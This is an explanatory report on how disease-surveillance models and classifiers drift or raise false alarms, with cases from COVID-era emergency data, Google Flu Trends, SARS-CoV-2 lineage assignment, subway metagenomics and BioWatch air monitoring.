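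Emergency department visits in the United States fell 42%, from an average of 2.10 million a week in April 2019 to 1.22 million in the same weeks of 2020. Visits for nonspecific chest pain fell by about 24,000 a week, but their share of all visits rose by 20%. Pneumonia's share rose to 1.91 times its 2019 level. If total visits in the coded records also fell by 42%, the number of pneumonia visits rose by only about 11% (1.91 × 0.58 = 1.11), and most of the increase in pneumonia's share came from the fall in total visits.

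*Describing the indirect impact of COVID-19 on healthcare utilisation* attributes the English declines partly to a likely true fall in illness and partly to a change in care-seeking. The disruption also lasted too long for a department to wait for it to end. *COVID-19 Pandemic–Associated Changes in Emergency Department Visits* (Adjemian, Hartnett and colleagues, 2021) found that US emergency visits in December 2020 and January 2021 were still 66% below the previous winter's level among children under five and 17% below it among adults. A model trained on all ages together would have applied the wrong correction to both groups.

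The systems were still somewhat useful in these conditions. In western Switzerland, total emergency department visits also fell during the first wave, but *Lessons from COVID-19 syndromic surveillance through emergency department activity* concludes that surveillance of those departments would have raised an alert at the start of the second wave.

Test results have a similar denominator problem. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily COVID-19 alert system that England ran in 316 local authorities from July 2020. The system compared the number of positive tests with the number expected given how many people had taken a test. An authority received a red rating if cases exceeded the threshold on two or more of the latest 14 days, or exceeded the expected value on 12 of them. On 8 March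 2021, secondary-school pupils began regular rapid testing, and the number of tests jumped, which at first lowered the proportion that were positive. About a week later testing fell back, the proportion rose again, and more authorities received red ratings.

Simms and colleagues judged this to be an artefact and removed test volume from the model. In their example authority, the rating changed from red to green. These ratings mattered because red authorities had received priority for extra testing and contact tracing the previous summer. However, without the number of tests, a model can register more testing as more infection. The team says that extra variables might have helped but that it had no time to add them during the pandemic.

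Growth in total visits can also hide an outbreak. Burkom and colleagues point out that a hospital may join a network without having a clinic for the syndrome of interest. If such a hospital adds 400 unrelated visits to the region in the example, the respiratory share falls from 10% to 7.1%. An outbreak that then added 40 respiratory visits would only bring the share back to about 10%.

### Google Flu Trends

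Google Flu Trends shows how far a model can drift when its inputs are only indirectly related to illness. From November 2008 it used web searches to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Google compared the 50 million most common searches with official illness figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). With so many candidates, some could have matched by chance or because they were popular in winter.

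Olson and colleagues measured the fit with R², the proportion of the weekly variation in the official figures that the estimates account for. R² was 0.91 in the years Google used to build the model and 0.64 afterwards. In New York it fell from 0.89 to 0.03, although that comparison used estimates for the state and records from the city.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Official figures for flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits that spring, while the model's estimate peaked at 1.5%. Over the whole wave, the model registered about 3% of the excess illness. Google released a new version in September 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) says Google developed it with data from the start of the pandemic. The new version reproduced 94% of the first wave, but it had been fitted to that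 wave.

In the winter of 2012–13 the new version overestimated flu instead. It estimated a peak of 10.6%, compared with the official 6.1%, and its total excess for the season was 2.7 times too high. It also put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Google recalibrated it again for the following winter, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

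Anyone monitoring this model by correlation alone would have missed its two worst failures. R² was still 0.91 for the spring wave of 2009 and 0.90 for the 2012–13 season, because it measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. Estimates that are always half or double the truth have an R² of 1.

Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits may have changed, and that the epidemics differed from those used to build the model in season, geography and patients' ages. A change in search habits is drift in P(y|x), because a search for flu symptoms is weaker evidence of flu when the news has prompted it. A later English system for COVID-19 searches included a correction for media interest.

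Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in 2015 without giving a reason. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the model's reputation for overestimating is probably undeserved, because the best-known criticism followed one anomalous season. That may be fair to the model's average accuracy, but it is a weaker defence of a surveillance tool, because health departments need surveillance most in anomalous seasons and the model had separately missed the 2009 wave.

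### How much history to use

The length of a rolling baseline affects how quickly it adapts to a harmless change and how easily it absorbs a slow outbreak. Suppose a county has 40 respiratory visits a day with a standard deviation of 6.3, so that an alert requires a count about 19 above the baseline mean. An outbreak then raises the count by one each day, to 41, 42, 43 and so on. The midpoint of C2's seven-day baseline is six days before today, so today's count is, on average, never more than six above the baseline mean. The county's visits could double without an alert, except by chance. With a 28-day baseline and the same two-day gap before today, the difference levels off at 16.5, which is still too small. A baseline from the previous year stays at 40, and the count reaches the threshold after about 19 days.

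If a new hospital increases the county's visits from 40 to 60 instead, C2 is likely to raise false alarms for three days. On the fourth day, the first of the higher counts enters the baseline and increases both its mean and its standard deviation, which lifts the threshold from 59 to about 73. With a baseline from the previous year, the threshold stays at 59 and more than half of ordinary days produce an alert until someone intervenes.

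Tokars and colleagues measured one part of this trade-off. They used records from 308 military health facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments, added visits to single days, and set each method's threshold so that it raised an alert on 1% of days in the original data. The table shows the share of these added increases detected by the version that adjusts for total visits.

| Baseline | Military facilities | Emergency departments |
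|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70.8% | 53.6% |
| 14 days | 76.8% | 60.9% |
| 28 days | 79.4% | 64.8% |

The longer baseline helped because 28 days give a steadier estimate of the standard deviation, so the threshold varies less from day to day. Tokars and colleagues found that baseline length did not affect the error in the expected count. This may explain the surprising result from New York City, since *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* judged longer baselines by that error.

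Long baselines do better in the table partly because of how the researchers built the test. They used one-day spikes, which can't contaminate their own baselines, and included no artificial change of level. We can therefore learn little from the test about slow outbreaks or new hospitals.

The Flexible Farrington Algorithm, which England adapted for COVID-19, normally fits trend and seasonal terms to five years of weekly counts. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against using more years, because reporting practices change over such long periods. The algorithm gives less weight to past weeks with counts far above its fitted curve, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the expected level. This works for sharp peaks, but counts in a slow rise may never be far enough above the curve to be given less weight.

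In 2020, five years of COVID-19 data did not exist, and testing policy was changing every few months. Simms and colleagues therefore shortened the baseline to 42 days, covering days 15 to 56 before the present. Leaving out the latest two weeks serves the same purpose as C2's two-day gap, but the model has to forecast across a longer gap. Its typical error was about 40 cases a day for forecasts one day ahead and 103 for forecasts 14 days ahead, when authorities averaged 216 cases a day. The team could not measure sensitivity or specificity because nobody knew when and where the true local surges had occurred.

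### Correcting for known changes

If staff know when a change happened, they don't have to choose one baseline length for everything. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for finding shifts in health data, recommends splitting the records at that date and documenting it as a boundary between dataset versions. A modeller can then train a separate model for each period or give priority to the later one.

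England began vaccinating babies against rotavirus, a common cause of gastroenteritis, in July 2013. *Adapting syndromic surveillance baselines after public health interventions* compared the pre-vaccine baselines with later counts of diarrhoea, vomiting and gastroenteritis. The gap between expected and observed counts grew by 42% to 198%, depending on the indicator. The researchers tried either lowering the baseline by a fixed step or changing its seasonal pattern. Both helped, but the seasonal change helped more, reducing the error by 4% to 75%.

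The Dutch researchers' alarm threshold for each month uses counts from that month and the months on either side of it over the previous five years. During the pandemic, notifications fell significantly for 10 of the 25 diseases they studied. Whooping cough notifications fell from an average of about 5,600 a year to 79 in 2021. Malaria and typhoid were significantly low only in 2020, whereas whooping cough and measles were still at about a third of their former rate after the restrictions had ended. Using the same set of "pandemic years" for every disease would therefore be wrong for many of them.

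Van Deursen and colleagues tried treating the affected months as missing, replacing them with the last normal year's values, and replacing them with the last normal baseline. The three corrections gave similar thresholds, which differed noticeably from the uncorrected one. But the number of months that exceeded the threshold changed only for malaria and mumps. One reason may be that very low years reduce the average but increase the standard deviation, and these changes have opposite effects on the threshold. They have not yet tested whether any of the corrections detects outbreaks better. All three also rely on the old level being a good guide to the new one, which is doubtful for a disease whose case counts have not returned to the old level.

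### Modelling several streams together

To handle unannounced changes in the data, Reis and colleagues proposed a model that monitors the ratios between data streams instead of the streams themselves. They used daily counts of respiratory, gastrointestinal and total visits from five hospitals, which gave 15 streams and 210 possible ratios. For each ratio, they estimated the trend and the weekly and yearly patterns from the first 1,214 days. On each later day, the model calculates how far each ratio lies above its prediction and ranks that error against past errors. It then averages the ranks over all ratios with a given stream as the numerator, and raises an alert if the average is high enough. The averaging limits the influence of a single hospital with unusual counts.

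The researchers added artificial week-long outbreaks that raised visits by 37.5% on the peak day. At 95% specificity, the ratio model detected 4.9 percentage points more of the respiratory outbreak days than a similar model of separate streams, and 6.0 points more of the gastrointestinal ones. Judging by the relative improvements they report, sensitivity rose from about 26% to 31% for respiratory outbreaks and from about 18% to 24% for gastrointestinal ones, so both models still missed most outbreak days.

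The ratio model had a larger advantage when the researchers raised or lowered all streams by the same proportion for 200 days. The separate-stream model deteriorated quickly, while the ratio model hardly changed. That result follows almost directly from the design, since multiplying every stream by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged. There is little real-world evidence of such uniform shifts. During the Sydney Olympics, injuries made up 21.53% of emergency visits, compared with 21.50% a year earlier, but total visits had risen by only 5%. The 2020 shift was not uniform, as the figures for chest pain and pneumonia show, and a ratio model could have raised false alarms then for the same reason the simple share did.

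Reis and colleagues also simulated a rush of worried but healthy people with one type of complaint. A model that compared respiratory visits at each hospital only with respiratory visits at other hospitals handled this well. For the same reason, it would miss a real respiratory epidemic that struck every hospital at once, so they recommend running it alongside the full model.

The choice of denominator also affects detection. Burkom and colleagues inserted artificial outbreaks into 1,402 days of counts of visits for rashes and tried dividing the counts by various other series. Dividing by random noise made detection worse than using the plain counts. Detection improved as the denominator shared more information with the rash counts, which they measured using a statistic called mutual information. However, they made their better denominators by adding multiples of the rash counts to the noise,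 so the test demonstrates the principle but doesn't show how often a health department will find a suitable series.

Another approach is to test each stream separately and combine the results. Rolka, Burkom and colleagues (2007), in *Issues in applied statistics for public health bioterrorism surveillance*, recommend Fisher's method for some cases. It calculates a combined p-value from the product of the streams' p-values. Each stream's p-value is the probability of a count at least that unusual on an ordinary day. Two streams with p-values of 0.06 would each miss a 0.05 threshold, but their combined p-value is about 0.024. Like the rule that two streams must agree, the method assumes the streams are independent, so it would count a lockdown that moves both as two pieces of evidence.

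Real data streams also diverge. In a large Maryland county in September 2003, sales of cold remedies and visits to civilian doctors rose, while military clinics and two emergency-department series showed no increase. Laboratory tests confirmed a sharp rise in influenza only from late November.

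## How evolution and database errors degrade sequence classifiers

Genetic sequences drift because organisms evolve, unlike counts of hospital visits, which drift because people and institutions change their habits. As a result, the correct label for a new sequence may be missing from a classifier's options. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had 1,293 named lineages (branches of its family tree that experts name to track its spread) in mid-2021 and more than 1,500 by February 2022. A model trained in 2021 could not assign a genome to any of the later lineages, however clear the evidence.

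Sequence classifiers compare each new sequence with a reference collection of labelled genomes, or with a model built from one. The collection always lags behind evolution, because a new variant must infect people, a laboratory must sequence it and experts must name it before the classifier can recognise it. The collection also lacks the many organisms that nobody has sequenced, and some of its labels are wrong.

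### How pangolin assigns a lineage

Pangolin is the standard program for assigning SARS-CoV-2 genomes to lineages. *Assignment of epidemiological lineages in an emerging pandemic using the pangolin tool* (O’Toole, Scher and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Curators use a family tree of genomes from around the world to designate new lineages by hand, for example when a variant has entered a new region and started to spread there. They list genomes that belong to each lineage, and the pangolin team trains a model on this list. When a laboratory submits a new genome, pangolin aligns it with an early genome from Wuhan and the model returns the most likely lineage.

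The genome has about 30,000 letters and gains roughly one change every two weeks, so related lineages may differ at only a few positions. The same mutation sometimes arises independently on different branches, and laboratories often fail to read part of a genome.

pangoLEARN, pangolin's machine-learning model, used a decision tree for much of the pandemic. This works like a flow chart. Each step checks the letter at one position, and the result determines what to check next, until the tree arrives at a lineage. The team had started with logistic regression, but training took too long as lineages multiplied. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, was slightly more accurate than a single tree, but the team chose the single tree because people could follow its decisions. It could classify 1,000 genomes in about 25 seconds.

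When a laboratory could not read a letter in a genome, pangoLEARN fills it in from the early reference genome, which can make a virus look more ancestral than it is. A B.1.177 genome might therefore be labelled B.1, which is correct but less specific, since B.1.177 descends from B.1. New recombinants, which combine parts of two lineages, are a worse problem because pangolin could only give them the name of an existing lineage.

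To test pangoLEARN on unfamiliar genomes, O'Toole and colleagues took one genome from each of 1,253 lineages and changed up to 10% of its letters at random. The model classified 94% of the unaltered genomes correctly, and 95% of all its correct answers came from genomes with less than 1.2% of their letters changed. The team cites this decline as a reason to retrain the model every week, but the virus would take about 14 years at its usual rate to accumulate 358 changes, or 1.2% of its genome. The more urgent reason for retraining was probably that the model had no labels for new lineages, even those that differed from old ones by only a few mutations.

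pUShER, pangolin's other method, keeps a family tree and looks for the place where the new genome fits with the fewest additional mutations. Suppose a genome has mutations A, B and C. Attaching it to a branch that already has A and B requires one more mutation, while attaching it to a branch with only A requires two. pUShER therefore attaches it to the branch with A and B and gives it that branch's lineage. It also needs regular updates, since the tree can only supply names that curators have already marked on it.

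### Stability across versions

The main comparison of the two methods is *SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignments using phylogenetic placement/UShER* (de Bernardi Schneider, Su and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included developers of both methods. They ran five versions of pangolin on 66,411 genomes from New York City and California, sampled between August and November 2021, when the Delta variant was dominant.

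A genome's label can change even when the old one was not a mistake. When curators split a lineage, some of its genomes should move to the new, more specific branch, such as from B.1 to B.1.2. The researchers therefore counted only moves to a lineage that did not descend from the previous one, such as from B.1.2 to B.1.3. With pangoLEARN, 27% of genomes made at least one such move over the five versions, compared with 7% for pUShER. Four of the five pangoLEARN versions used the decision tree, but the fifth, in pangolin 4, used a random forest, and the researchers warn that the 27% is little evidence of how stable that version is.

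A method can be stable but wrong, so the researchers also measured accuracy by comparing the version 4 labels for 60,719 of the genomes with those from two other programs, MAPLE and Nextclade. pUShER agreed slightly more often than pangoLEARN with both MAPLE (78.8% of genomes versus 76.9%) and Nextclade (97.5% versus 96.1%). The low agreement with MAPLE may be due to errors in MAPLE, since about 10,200 of its disagreements with each method came from the same small group of Delta lineages.

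pangoLEARN and pUShER disagreed more often on newer samples. In pangolin 4, they agreed on 97% of the 2021 genomes, probably because similar genomes were in pangoLEARN's training data, but on only 87% of 9,717 genomes from April 2022. Much of the disagreement concerned BA.2.3, a branch of the Omicron variant. pangoLEARN assigned 1,662 genomes to it and pUShER 483. After an update, they assigned 392 and 395. A health department that relied on the earlier pangoLEARN model would have put BA.2.3 at 17% of the sample instead of 4%, and might have wasted time investigating a variant that seemed to be spreading fast.

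Pangolin also had fixed rules, called Scorpio, that checked for the defining mutations of the most worrying variants and could overrule either method. The rules helped when pangoLEARN had too few examples of a new variant. But many early BA.4 and BA.5 genomes were low-quality and lacked some of the defining mutations, so Scorpio replaced correct labels with BA.2. Since version 4.1, Scorpio no longer overrules pUShER.

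Version 4, released in April 2022, made pUShER the default. De Bernardi Schneider and colleagues attribute the change to its accuracy and performance. A more basic reason to prefer it is that a lineage is by definition a branch of a family tree, so placing a genome on the tree identifies its lineage directly. pUShER is slower, but the paper cites an estimate of about $43 in cloud computing to reclassify six million genomes. Its labels are less stable for incomplete genomes, whereas the number of labels pangoLEARN gave a genome did not seem to depend on completeness.

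### What the accuracy figures measure

Nextstrain's *Nextclade as pango lineage classifier* gives pUShER a score of 99.7%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The test used genomes that Nextstrain downloaded from GISAID, a shared database, in mid-February 2022, and about 1.2 million of them had labels from the curators. The scores below are for genomes from the preceding 12 months, weighted by how common each lineage was in the database.

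| Standard of comparison | Nextclade | pangoLEARN | pUShER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curators' labels | 97.8% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Majority of the three methods | 97.7% | 99.0% | 95.7% |

Curators had often used the UShER tree to choose which genomes to label, and pUShER relies on a smaller version of the same tree. Both pUShER and pangoLEARN had also learned from the labelled genomes, so the first row doesn't measure how well they handle new ones. The labelled genomes also weren't typical. Only about 400 of some 500,000 genomes from the lineage BA.1.1 had a label.

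The second row reverses the ranking of the two pangolin methods. Its standard is also unreliable, because Nextclade and pangoLEARN might make the same mistake, and their majority call would then count as correct over pUShER's. Nextstrain concludes that a good evaluation would need labels derived from neither UShER nor Nextclade. Without such labels, the best reasons to prefer pUShER are its stability and the BA.2.3 episode rather than the 99.7% figure.

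### How a fragment gets a species name

Pangolin starts with most of a genome from a virus that the laboratory has already identified, whereas metagenomic surveillance starts with millions of short fragments, called reads, from an unknown mixture of organisms. *Filtering for truth*, which presents a method for reducing errors, gives a read length of about 300 letters for common machines and several thousand for newer "long-read" ones.

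Kraken, a widely used classifier, cuts each read into overlapping pieces of fixed length, such as 31 letters. It looks up each piece in an index of the reference genomes and assigns the read to the species with the most support. If a piece occurs in several species, it counts as evidence only for the group that contains them all.

This precaution works only if the relevant species are in the database. Suppose a harmless bacterium shares a stretch of DNA with a dangerous one, but only the dangerous one has a reference genome. A read from that stretch of the harmless bacterium's DNA will then match only the dangerous one, and the result will not appear ambiguous. This false positive becomes a false alarm if it causes the system to raise an alert.

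Reference databases can have large gaps. According to *Evaluation of shotgun metagenomics as a diagnostic tool for infectious gastroenteritis* (2025), the standard database for Kraken 2 contains complete genomes of bacteria, archaea, fungi, viruses and protozoa, along with human sequences, so it has no plants and no animals other than humans. The study used the June 2022 edition, which lacks anything sequenced since. As a precaution, the researchers ran a second classifier on samples that should have contained no pathogens.

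### How wrong labels spread

A database can also mislabel an organism. The bacterium *Gemmiger formicilis* should be classified with other common human gut bacteria. Dumitras and Pop report in *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases* that the main US sequence database received a gene from this bacterium in 2008 and filed it under the wrong class, the alphaproteobacteria, in about 2012 or 2013. Other databases copied the label, and scientists at conferences began remarking on how many alphaproteobacteria they were finding in human stool. Someone noticed the mistake before it affected published results, but a US government list of species names still had the wrong class in April 2026.

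Contamination can corrupt a record even if its label is right. Researchers found DNA from *Mycoplasma*, a group of bacteria that includes human pathogens, in many published human genomes. Laboratories often begin a metagenomic analysis by discarding every read that matches a human reference sequence. If that reference contains *Mycoplasma* DNA, they may mistake reads from a *Mycoplasma* infection for human DNA and discard them, which lowers sensitivity without any visible error. The same contamination can also make human samples appear to contain the bacterium.

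Dumitras and Pop quote an estimate that 18% of genomic records for microorganisms relevant to biodefence give the wrong species or serotype (a subdivision of a species), and that about 60% lack information on where the sample came from. They worry that someone could poison databases deliberately, but errors also arise easily by accident. *Data mining of public genomic repositories* (2025) lists laboratory equipment, chemical kits, researchers and neighbouring samples as sources of stray DNA. It recommends a check whenever two samples from one project contain the same strain of a pathogen. The review *Acute Respiratory Infections (ARIs)* reports that the enzyme laboratories use to convert viral RNA into DNA has contained traces of horse and mouse viruses.

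### Plague and anthrax in the New York subway

In February 2015, newspapers reported that scientists had found plague and anthrax in the New York subway. The stories were based on *Geospatial Resolution of Human and Bacterial Diversity with City-Scale Metagenomics* (Afshinnekoo, Meydan and colleagues, 2015). The researchers had sequenced DNA from 1,457 samples, mostly taken from surfaces in the city's 466 open subway stations. Nearly half of the DNA matched no known organism. The known pathogens they reported included *Yersinia pestis*, which causes plague, and *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax. They suggested that these were part of a normal urban microbiome, since nobody had fallen ill.

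Yong (2015) reports in *There's No Plague on the NYC Subway. No Platypuses Either* that the plague matches came from three samples and the anthrax matches from two. Microbiologists told him that the same DNA also occurs in common, harmless bacteria. They also pointed to other odd results, such as abundant DNA from the Mediterranean fruit fly, which does not live in the continental United States. Afshinnekoo and colleagues had suspected that matches to a mountain beetle came from an unsequenced city insect, and noted that the database had no cockroach genome, reasoning that should have made them doubt the plague matches too.

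The team had tested its methods on a control sample of known bacteria and set thresholds for an estimated specificity of at least 99%. That specificity can still allow many false detections when a program considers thousands of species. If 10,000 absent species each had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, every sample would produce about 100 false detections.

Christopher Mason, the senior author, re-examined the evidence in a microBEnet post, *The long road from Data to Wisdom, and from DNA to Pathogen*. Almost none of the DNA regions unique to the plague bacterium had any matching reads. Some reads matched plague best in the American and Japanese databases, but matched *Enterobacter*, a different genus, better in the European one. Version 1.7 of one classifier found plague, but version 2.0 did not. Mason also conceded the base-rate argument that plague is so rare on the East Coast that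 a false positive would have been a reasonable assumption. He had reported the matches partly because anyone who ran the same programs on the public data would have seen them.

Ackelsberg and colleagues (2015) then challenged the findings in a letter to the journal. Keener's *Subway Microbiome Study Revised* identifies them as officials at CDC and New York City's health department. The original researchers withdrew their most specific evidence in their reply, *Modern Methods for Delineating Metagenomic Complexity*. They had reported that reads consistently covered the gene for a plague toxin, but they had located the gene using a different reference sequence, and no reads matched it. They now found no strong evidence that either organism was present.

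The journal published the corrected paper on 29 July 2015, almost six months after the headlines. In April 2016, at readers' request, it added a list of every change to the text. Afshinnekoo and colleagues had removed the claim about a normal microbiome and added that the samples lacked a mutation that often distinguishes anthrax from its relatives.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion in *BLAST-based validation of metagenomic sequence assignments*. They ran Kraken on one of the samples with suspected anthrax, and it assigned 676 reads to the anthrax bacterium. They then searched for each read in a larger database and kept only those that matched the anthrax bacterium clearly better than anything else. None of the 676 reads passed, even when they greatly relaxed the required margin.

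Gonzalez, Vázquez-Baeza and colleagues (2016), in *Avoiding Pandemic Fears in the Subway and Conquering the Platypus*, showed how common such errors were. They searched the automated results for 25,943 public samples on one analysis server and found 17 million matches to the duck-billed platypus, including some in samples from Brazil and Kyrgyzstan, far from its native Australia. They also found 1,344 matches to the Tasmanian tiger and 11 to the dodo, both extinct. They proposed comparing each read with two databases, one of the target organism and one of everything else that might be present. This exposes many false matches, but it can't help when the true source is in neither database.

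### False positives in recent work

Anthrax is particularly difficult to identify because its near neighbour *Bacillus cereus* is common in soil, which also complicates air monitoring. *Fine-scale differentiation between Bacillus anthracis and Bacillus cereus group signatures* (2018) describes a test on artificial mixtures of sequences from the two species. KrakenHLL, a refined version of Kraken, reported anthrax in all seven mixtures that contained only *B. cereus*. The paper's own method first estimates how many apparent anthrax sequences a given amount of *B. cereus* would produce, and reports anthrax only if there are clearly more. It reported none in those seven mixtures, but missed the smallest trace of real anthrax DNA in the test.

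The problem remains in 2026. *Complementary Use of Shotgun Metagenomics and Multiplex PCR for Pathogen Detection* compared metagenomics with PCR, a test for chosen genetic targets, on samples from frequently touched surfaces. When a single pair of matching reads counted as a detection, metagenomics detected the target in 10 of the 14 cases where PCR was positive (71%), but also in 37% of the cases where PCR was negative.

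Requiring ten pairs of reads did not solve the problem. Agreement with the 14 positive PCR results fell from ten to five, while detections in the negative cases fell only by a third, to 25%. When the researchers compared the initial ten agreements with reference genomes, only four had good support and four had none.

These percentages are very uncertain because they rest on only 14 positive results. Some of the extra detections may be real organisms that PCR missed, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as sensitivity and specificity. Still, the samples resemble what environmental surveillance would collect, with little microbial DNA and a great deal of human DNA. Treangen and Pop (2018), in *You can't always sequence your way out of a tight spot*, argue that laboratories still need targeted tests and cultures alongside sequencing, and the surface study's results are consistent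 with that view.

More specialised classifiers may help. *TDKC (Target Distilled K-mer Classifier)*, also from 2026, presents a program that looks only for a chosen panel of pathogens. Its developers added synthetic material from one virus at a time to samples known to be negative, and counted reads assigned to any other virus on the panel as false positives. TDKC had the fewest false positives, or tied for the fewest, in every sample when compared with four other classifiers, including Kraken 2. The test measures confusion between pathogens on the panel in fairly clean samples, so it doesn't show how the program would perform on samples from a subway bench, where most of the DNA comes from organisms outside the panel, many of which have no reference genome.

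## False alarms in BioWatch, the US air-monitoring programme

From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 detections of dangerous bacteria in the air of American cities. None involved an attack or a threat to public health. Most occurred because a harmless organism shared DNA with a dangerous one, as with the supposed plague in the New York subway. Unlike the subway researchers, who had months to reconsider their findings, BioWatch officials sometimes had to decide within hours whether to disrupt a major public event.

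### From filter to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described BioWatch's sampling and testing process in its 2015 report *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements Until System Capabilities Are Established*. About 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, draw air through filters in more than 30 urban areas. A technician normally removes each filter after 24 hours and takes it to a state or local public health laboratory, where staff cut it into four pieces and extract DNA from one.

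The laboratory then looks for threat agents with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. A test for one such stretch, or signature, is called an assay. In the screening step, staff run one assay for each of five threat agents. If one is positive, they run several more assays for other signatures of the same agent. If these are positive too, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, or BAR, the programme's version of an alert.

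Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to 4 and laboratory work up to 8. An agent that reaches the filter at the start of the sampling period may take 36 hours to detect, and one that arrives at the end about 12. DHS quotes 8 to 12 hours, but counts only from when the technician removes the filter. If a collector started at noon on the day of a football match, the result might not arrive until midnight the next day. Staff can shorten the delay by changing filters more often, but each change requires another trip and another round of tests.

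When BioWatch reports a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR), a local committee of public health officials, first responders and others works with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to decide whether the public is at risk and how to respond. The committee needs information from other sources, such as whether hospitals are seeing unusual cases. The DHS inspector general found that problems with information sharing in BioWatch reduced the country's readiness for a biological attack (DHS OIG, 2021).

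### Relatives of the tularemia bacterium

All 149 BARs came from assays for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*. Most involved *F. tularensis*, which causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, a disease that can be fatal. GAO reports that experts attributed these detections to a closely related bacterium that occurs naturally and does not cause disease.

*Francisella* has many such relatives. *Reorganized Genomic Taxonomy of Francisellaceae Enables Design of Robust Environmental PCR Assays* (Öhrman, Sahl and colleagues, 2021) lists relatives found in seawater, warm springs, ice machines and air-conditioning cooling towers. Cooling systems can spray bacteria into the air, which would explain how these relatives reach filters in city centres. Öhrman and colleagues infer from this that relatives probably caused the BioWatch results, though they did not examine the filters.

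Assay designers can only compare a signature with the organisms they know about, and experts told GAO that nobody had reason to find out how common these relatives were before BioWatch. Many of them are also difficult or impossible to grow in a laboratory. The assays therefore had the same weakness as a sequence classifier with an incomplete reference database.

The second round of assays was supposed to catch such mistakes. Requiring several positive results works well when errors are independent, as in the earlier example of two data streams. But a near neighbour of the tularemia bacterium that shares one of its signatures may well share others, and can then test positive on every assay.

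To find better signatures, Öhrman and colleagues compared 327 genomes of the tularemia bacterium with 172 from its relatives. They looked for regions nearly identical in every genome of the first group and with no close match in the second. They found very few, and only two were within genes and long enough to use. They tested three assays, one new and two already published, on DNA from 40 strains of the tularemia bacterium and 44 strains of other species, and concluded that specific detection in water and on air filters was possible. However, they expect that many environmental *Francisella* species remain undiscovered, and nobody can test an assay against those.

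### How the assays changed

The programme dropped its *Brucella* assays in March 2008 because CDC had moved the bacterium to a lower threat category. Dropping them also removed one source of false alarms.

In August 2011, BioWatch adopted a stricter cut-off for the number of PCR cycles within which a signal must appear. If the DNA doubles perfectly in each cycle, lowering the cut-off by three cycles, for example, would mean that a sample needed 2³ = 8 times as much matching DNA at the start to count as positive. A stricter cut-off excludes faint signals, including those that arise when PCR copies the wrong DNA, but it also makes a faint trace of a real threat agent easier to miss.

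Between November 2011 and December 2012, the programme also replaced the screening assays. Laboratories had used CDC's assays for both screening and verification, but they now screened with Defense Department assays that detected different signatures. In December 2012, BioWatch introduced verification assays designed to distinguish disease-causing *Francisella* from its harmless relatives.

There were no BARs from then until the end of 2014. GAO considers this consistent with better specificity but not proof of it, because the number of BARs had varied widely in earlier years without explanation. A less sensitive system would also raise fewer alerts, and the stricter cut-off probably reduced sensitivity somewhat. But the last set of assays directly addressed the known cause, so they probably account for at least part of the decline.

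The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in 2015 that there would be no permanent solution. Bacteria continue to evolve, so new near neighbours will appear. The Academies recommended that BioWatch keep testing its assays against panels of near neighbours and update the panels over time.

### The period and the number of tests

Sources give different but compatible periods for the 149 alerts. GAO and Öhrman and colleagues give 2003 to 2014. *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats* (Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues, 2018) gives 2003 to 2012, although it cites GAO. GAO found no BARs after the change of assays in December 2012, so all 149 must have occurred by the end of that year.

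The number of tests is less certain, but the size of the network gives a rough estimate. If 600 collectors each produce one filter a day, laboratories test 219,000 filters a year, or about 2.2 million from 2005 to 2014. (The network was smaller in its first two years.) At five screening assays per filter, those 2.2 million filters required about 11 million assays, not counting verification.

On this estimate, about one filter in 15,000 produced a BAR, and specificity was above 99.99%. That is far higher than for most systems described so far, but BioWatch still produced more than one false alarm a month nationally until the end of 2012. Since there was no attack to detect, the positive predictive value (PPV) was zero.

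### Two meanings of "false positive"

A BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) is evidence that DNA with certain signatures was on a filter. Officials need to know whether someone has released a biological weapon, but a BAR alone cannot establish this because the DNA could have got there in several ways.

| What was on the filter | Did the test find real DNA with the target signatures? | Had an attack occurred? |
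|---|---|---|
| No matching DNA, but the test misfired | No | No |
| A near neighbour with the same signatures | Yes | No |
| A threat agent from a natural source | Yes | No |
| A threat agent that someone had released | Yes | Yes |

The third row describes a real possibility. Dunbar and colleagues point out that the bacteria that cause anthrax occur naturally in US soil and those that cause tularemia in US water, and that small numbers of both may become airborne. They suspect the air contains too few live bacteria to make people ill, because doctors in BioWatch cities have not reported the lung form of either disease.

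DHS officials used to deny that the mistaken alerts were false positives. They argued that the system had detected something in the environment, even if it was harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*. This is a fair defence of the laboratories, because if a near neighbour's DNA was on the filter, the PCR worked as designed and a more careful technician would have got the same result. The right remedy was therefore to choose better signatures.

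But officials at CDC and others called all 149 results false positives, and they have the stronger case. If the filter holds only a near neighbour, the threat agent is absent, so a positive result is wrong by GAO's definition of specificity. The defence is more convincing for the third row of the table, where the test identified the species correctly. Even then, the result would be a false alarm given the programme's purpose, which OMB's *Homeland Security Biowatch Program* describes as detecting the intentional release of selected agents.

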